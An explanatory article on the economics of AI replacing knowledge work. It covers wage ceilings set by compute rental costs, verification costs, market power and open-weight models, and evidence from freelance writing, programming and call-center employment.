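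A worker competes with the price an employer actually pays for AI, so the ceiling on wages in early 2026 was probably closer to $18 than to $2. Many office workers in poorer countries earn less than that.

### When chips are scarce, wages set rents

Zhu's formula takes the rental rate as given, but the rate rises if employers want more machine work than the available chips can do. An employer will pay up to W ÷ (λ × k) for a chip-hour, since a chip-hour saves that much in wages. If a chip replaces people who earn $40 an hour, with λ = 1 and k = 0.5, a chip-hour is worth $80 to the employer. In a shortage, employers would bid the rental rate up towards $80, which would raise the ceiling on wages back towards $40. The wage would then determine the rental rate until enough new chips arrived to bring both down.

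Chips are scarce compared with the amount of human work. 01.me estimated that the chips available for inference in early 2026 could run 6.8 million agents at once, while the world has about a billion knowledge workers. Agents don't sleep, so if the work were spread evenly over the week, the same chips could replace about 29 million people working 40 hours a week, or about 3% of knowledge workers.

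If half a chip-hour could replace an hour of work that costs $40, chips this scarce should rent for far more than $9. The low rent is therefore evidence that agents are not perfect substitutes for workers. Agents probably still fail too often, need too much checking or don't fit the way most companies work.

k should fall as models and software improve. The low end of the range estimated earlier is a fivefold annual fall in the cost of a given task, which would reduce a $2 ceiling to 8 cents after two years. But if k halves while rents double, the ceiling doesn't change. Zhu also points out that the formula limits the hourly wage but not the number of paid hours. If demand for the work is elastic enough, total pay could grow even as the wage falls.

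01.me projects that by 2030 there will be enough chips to run more agents than there are knowledge workers, at $72 a month per agent. The projection depends on a 14-fold gain in efficiency and a tenfold increase in chips, so the date could easily be wrong by several years.

### Will there be enough new work?

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, the economist Luis Garicano (2025) argues that abundant AI won't make human work worthless as long as companies keep finding new things for AI to do. He models work as a series of problems, each worth the same once solved. He calls a problem an opportunity when it is ready for someone to attempt. AI and people each solve some share of the problems they attempt, and they can pass the ones they fail to solve to someone who knows more.

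The outcome depends on what is scarce and whether AI can work without a person.

| Situation | What is scarce | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| More opportunities than AI can attempt | Computing capacity | Everyone has work, and wages reflect the computing that people save |
| More capacity than opportunities, and AI can work alone | Opportunities | People who know less than the AI lose their jobs |
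| More capacity than opportunities, but every task needs a person | People | Everyone has work, and wages become more equal |

Garicano thinks radiology resembles the last case. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 a model was outperforming them on some tests. But in 2025 demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs. Legal liability and the variety of real cases still kept a person involved in every diagnosis.

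In the second situation, most of the income goes to whoever owns the scarce opportunities. Garicano's main result is that this situation won't last if creating an opportunity is cheap enough. Creating one means describing the job, supplying the data, checking the result and arranging payment. Suppose this costs C, and the expected value of letting AI attempt the problem is z. Competition removes any profit, so z has to cover both C and the rent for the computing:

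r = z − C

For example, if a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80% of the problems it attempts, an attempt is worth $80 on average. If creating an opportunity for an attempt costs $30, companies can pay up to $50 for the computing. They will keep creating opportunities until all the chips are busy. A person who solves a problem then saves computing worth $50, so that person's work has value too. If creating an opportunity costs $90, no one creates any, so chips sit idle and their rent falls to zero.

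A positive wage can still be very low, as Zhu's $2 shows. Garicano also assumes that each solved problem is worth the same as the one before it. In most markets the ten-thousandth report is worth less than the first, so companies would eventually stop creating opportunities even if C stayed low.

Computing can't stay free for long, because rental prices eventually have to cover the cost of new chips. That would leave a low but positive ceiling on wages for tasks that agents can do alone, and people would earn more only where companies still need them.

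### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people will be needed mainly to check the work. In their model, every task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing grows, and a cost to verify:

cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. For some programming errors it is milliseconds, but for an investment it can be years. More experienced people can judge the result sooner. A company uses AI when the AI costs less than the worker's wage, but it can do so safely only if it is willing to pay what it costs to check the work.

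| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Companies can use AI safely | Companies are tempted to use AI unchecked |
| Expensive to automate | People do the work | People do the work, and others can't easily judge it |

Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour, the expert's experience counts as 4 in the formula, and the company will spend up to $80 on verification. If the feedback time is two hours, verification costs $50, which the company can afford. If the feedback time is ten hours, it costs $250, and the company has to leave the work to people or use AI without proper checks. If experience falls from 4 to 2, verifying even the two-hour task costs $100, which is over the limit.

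Experience could well fall as AI takes over routine work, because people gain experience by doing that work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, if AI takes over 60% of the routine hours and people get no other practice to replace them, the stock of experience eventually falls by 60% and verification costs 2.5 times as much.

The cost of checking sets a second lower limit on the price of knowledge work. If a report takes $5 of inference and six minutes of checking by an expert paid $100 an hour, it costs $15 in total. Even if inference became free, the report would still cost $10. Catalini and colleagues expect wages for easily measured tasks to fall towards the cost of computing, while people who can verify work and take responsibility for it earn more. This is a plausible reading of their model, but the core version takes the wage as given, so it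 doesn't derive what either group would earn.

A company could also have one AI check another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that two models may miss the same errors, which would make the results look safer than they are. The price of work should fall furthest where a correct answer is easy to recognize, as with a mathematical proof or a program that has good tests, because checking is much less of a bottleneck there.

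### Market power and "double harm"

So far, buyers have paid roughly what machine work costs to produce. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) ask what happens if a single foreign company sells the AI and can charge much more. In their main model, one sector adopts AI and stops using less-skilled workers, who move to another sector. Wages there fall because each additional worker adds less to output.

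Companies in the model either adopt AI completely or not at all, so a small increase in its price doesn't lead them to hire anyone back. This can cause what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm." Workers lose income when AI displaces them. If its seller then raises the price, the goods these workers buy become more expensive, but their old jobs don't return.

The seller can't charge more than a company saves by adopting AI. Suppose AI replaces two hours of less-skilled work per unit of output. At $20 an hour, it saves $40 at first. Once many companies have adopted it, displaced workers push the wage down to $15, so a company could hire people to do the same work for $30. If the need for skilled labor is unchanged and there is no separate access fee, the seller can then charge at most $30 per unit. This is the reverse of Zhu's model, in which cheap AI limits wages.

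Athey and Scott Morton split the change in a country's real income into three factors:

(old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (new income ÷ old income)

α is the share of spending that goes to the AI-using sector, F is the usual fixed cost of starting a company there, φ is a fixed fee for access to AI, and σ measures how easily customers switch between products. The second factor accounts for the choice customers lose when a high access fee keeps companies out. The table uses invented numbers, with α = 0.5 and σ = 3.

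| | Cheap AI | Expensive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost falls by 50% or 10% | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| No access fee, or a fee of a quarter of F | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| National income falls by 5% or 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Real income with AI, compared with none | 34% higher | 10% lower |

Companies may adopt AI even when the country as a whole loses. Each considers its own costs, but not its effect on other people's wages or the money that goes abroad. Capping only one of the AI seller's two fees may not help, because the seller can raise the other.

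An economic model with a single foreign seller poorly describes the market in December 2026, because several developers compete at almost every level of quality. It fits better where a country's companies all depend on one product that is hard to replace.

Zhu also seems to disagree with Athey and Scott Morton about whether expensive AI protects workers. Zhu calculates that a tax on computing would raise the wage ceiling, while Athey and Scott Morton find that a higher price usually makes workers worse off. They can both be right, depending on how close the cost of AI is to the cost of a worker. If a person charges $20 for a task that AI does for $2, doubling the price of AI saves no jobs, but if AI costs $18, a 20% increase could save many.

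### Who gets the saving when weights are open

Open-weight models change who benefits when machines replace expensive work. In the report example, a person charges $100, while the AI version costs $5 to serve and $10 to check, so AI saves $85 before any markup. The table compares three markets: one where a closed developer has no competitors, one where it competes with a slightly weaker open-weight model that is worth $7 less to the buyer, and one where the open-weight model is just as good.

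| | Closed developer alone | Slightly weaker open model available | Equally good open model available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the model's work | $89 | $12 | $5 |
| Checking | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Buyer's total cost | $99 | $22 | $15 |
| Buyer's saving | $1 | $78 | $85 |
| Developer's income above serving cost | $84 | $7 | $0 |

A closed developer with no competitors keeps nearly all of the saving. When an open-weight model is available, most of the saving goes to the buyer, even if that model is slightly worse. Open weights also limit both usage fees and access fees, since a buyer can avoid both by moving to a company that hosts the open model. A country can run an open-weight model in its own data centers and keep more of the spending at home, though it may still have to import the chips.

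Open weights don't protect the people who used to write the reports. In the first column, a person can still find work by charging slightly less than $99, but in the last column they have to charge less than $15. Everyone who buys reports benefits from the lower price, while the much smaller group of people who used to write them bears the loss.

The buyer in this example may be a law firm or an agency that resells the work, in which case its clients benefit only if such firms compete. 01.me estimates that a digital employee's monthly price is about $510 at the cloud company, $980 after the model developer's markup and $2,950 for the customer. Open weights can directly remove at most the $470 that the developer adds. Most of the markup is added by the application, and it will shrink only if rivals use cheap models to build competing products.

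### Writing, design and translation

Freelance marketplaces are a good place to look for early effects because clients can stop hiring at once. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes studies from the first years after ChatGPT's release. In one, postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do fell 21% compared with more manual jobs, and postings for image creation fell 17%. In another, demand for writing and translation dropped, most sharply for short jobs.

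*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of translation and writing which found that the number of jobs fell faster than the number of active freelancers, so those who remained faced more competition. Earnings fell most for low-quality and high-volume work, as we would expect if machines replaced the easiest tasks first.

Studies that compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones can rule out a general slump on the marketplace, but not a problem that affected only the exposed jobs, such as companies cutting their marketing budgets.

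Newer data suggest that the decline in freelance writing has continued. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares job postings on the freelance marketplace Upwork with a sample of ChatGPT conversations. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Over the following year, content writing's share of all postings fell by almost a third, from 1.84% to 1.27%. Content writing made up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations.

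Writing fits a pattern that held for 43 of 63 kinds of work, which either lost share on Upwork and were relatively common in ChatGPT or gained share and were relatively rare there. The other 20 went the opposite way. Video and animation also fits the pattern, since it gained share and Chin and colleagues classify it as having little AI use. But they measured only ChatGPT conversations, which would miss specialized video generators. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the results, and they present the results as descriptive.

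These studies measure only the work that clients hire people to do. If a shop used to order 100 product descriptions from a freelancer and now generates 1,000 with AI, its postings disappear even though the amount of writing has grown tenfold. We therefore can't infer from a fall in postings whether demand for writing is elastic.

Evidence on prices is much thinner. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. One said his community had an unwritten rule never to design a logo for less than $5, but people were now charging $1 to $3. He mainly blamed inexperienced newcomers who undercut everyone else, then template sites and AI. Another freelancer said clients offered her less because "I can do this with AI, too."

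That client lowered the price without using AI. Zhu's ceiling can work the same way, since an employer only needs a believable alternative to bargain with. Hasan calls the freelancers' position an "adoption bind". They adopt AI to keep up, but the price of their work falls when clients and competitors have the same tools. Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, so the interviews help explain how prices could fall but don't measure how much they have fallen.

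Producing the text can account for little of what professional translators still charge. At GPT-6 Luna's list price, translating 1,000 words costs less than a tenth of a cent, so clients who still pay a professional are paying for better quality, careful checking or someone who will take responsibility for mistakes.

### Programming

Coding is one of the things AI agents do best, but programming's share of Upwork postings has not declined as writing's has. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, web development's share of all postings fell by 1.98 percentage points and small scripts' share fell by 0.35, while mobile development's rose by 2.27 and software testing's by 0.58. Together, these four categories gained about half a point. The growth in testing's share fits Catalini and colleagues' view that checking becomes more important, although the total number of postings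 may have fallen.

Chin and colleagues also compared AI-related postings with others for the same kind of work in the same month. The AI-related jobs ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving AI output.

| | AI-related postings compared with others |
|---|---|
| Fixed-price project budget | 52% higher |
| Hourly rate offered | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days | 41% higher |

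Clients were buying more hours for AI-related work at almost the same price per hour. AI may have created larger projects that still need people, or clients who already had large projects may have been more likely to ask for AI skills.

Experienced programmers seem to be doing better than beginners. The early studies summarized in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* found more demand for skilled freelancers in fields such as machine learning, but less for novices in the same fields. A developer told Hasan that clients often build 60% to 70% of a project with AI, get stuck and then hire someone fairly senior to finish it. In that case, the senior developer's hourly rate may hold up even though the client buys fewer hours.

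Garicano cites payroll data in which early-career employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI. This is consistent with the Missing Junior Loop, but companies also hire fewer beginners when business is slow or borrowing is expensive.

### Call centers

Call centers offer a longer record. By October 2026, global employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline is small, but it has lasted too long to be a likely random dip.

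It began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who changed jobs moved to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Athey and Scott Morton's model similarly predicts that displaced workers will move into lower-wage jobs.

In the Philippines, by contrast, one of the main destinations for outsourced calls, the outsourcing industry was still growing in 2025. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that it employed about 1.9 million people that year and earned $40 billion. It added roughly 60,000 workers, or about 3%. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* cites figures showing that employment has nearly doubled since 2016. The industry total also includes information technology and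 other office services, so it could grow even if call centers were shrinking.

AI may also be moving some jobs between countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that better language tools make it easier to trade labor across borders. In earlier research on eBay, automatic translation of listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Low-wage offshore workers may still cost less than a complete AI product, particularly if the product costs close to $18 an hour.

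Customer service jobs in the United States were already declining before ChatGPT, as companies moved work abroad and customers began to use websites instead of calling. Employers' layoff figures are a poor way to separate these causes from the effects of AI. HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* describes how Commonwealth Bank of Australia reduced its use of an offshore contractor after introducing AI. Hundreds of people lost their jobs, but the bank recorded no formal layoffs.

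The 5.3% decline is also smaller than AI assistants alone could have caused. In a study cited by Hasan, an assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by 15% on average. If every call center achieved that and the number of calls stayed the same, call centers would need 13% fewer people. Either most centers haven't achieved such gains, or cheaper service has led companies to handle more calls. We would need data on the number of calls and the price per call, as well as the number of workers, to tell these explanations apart.
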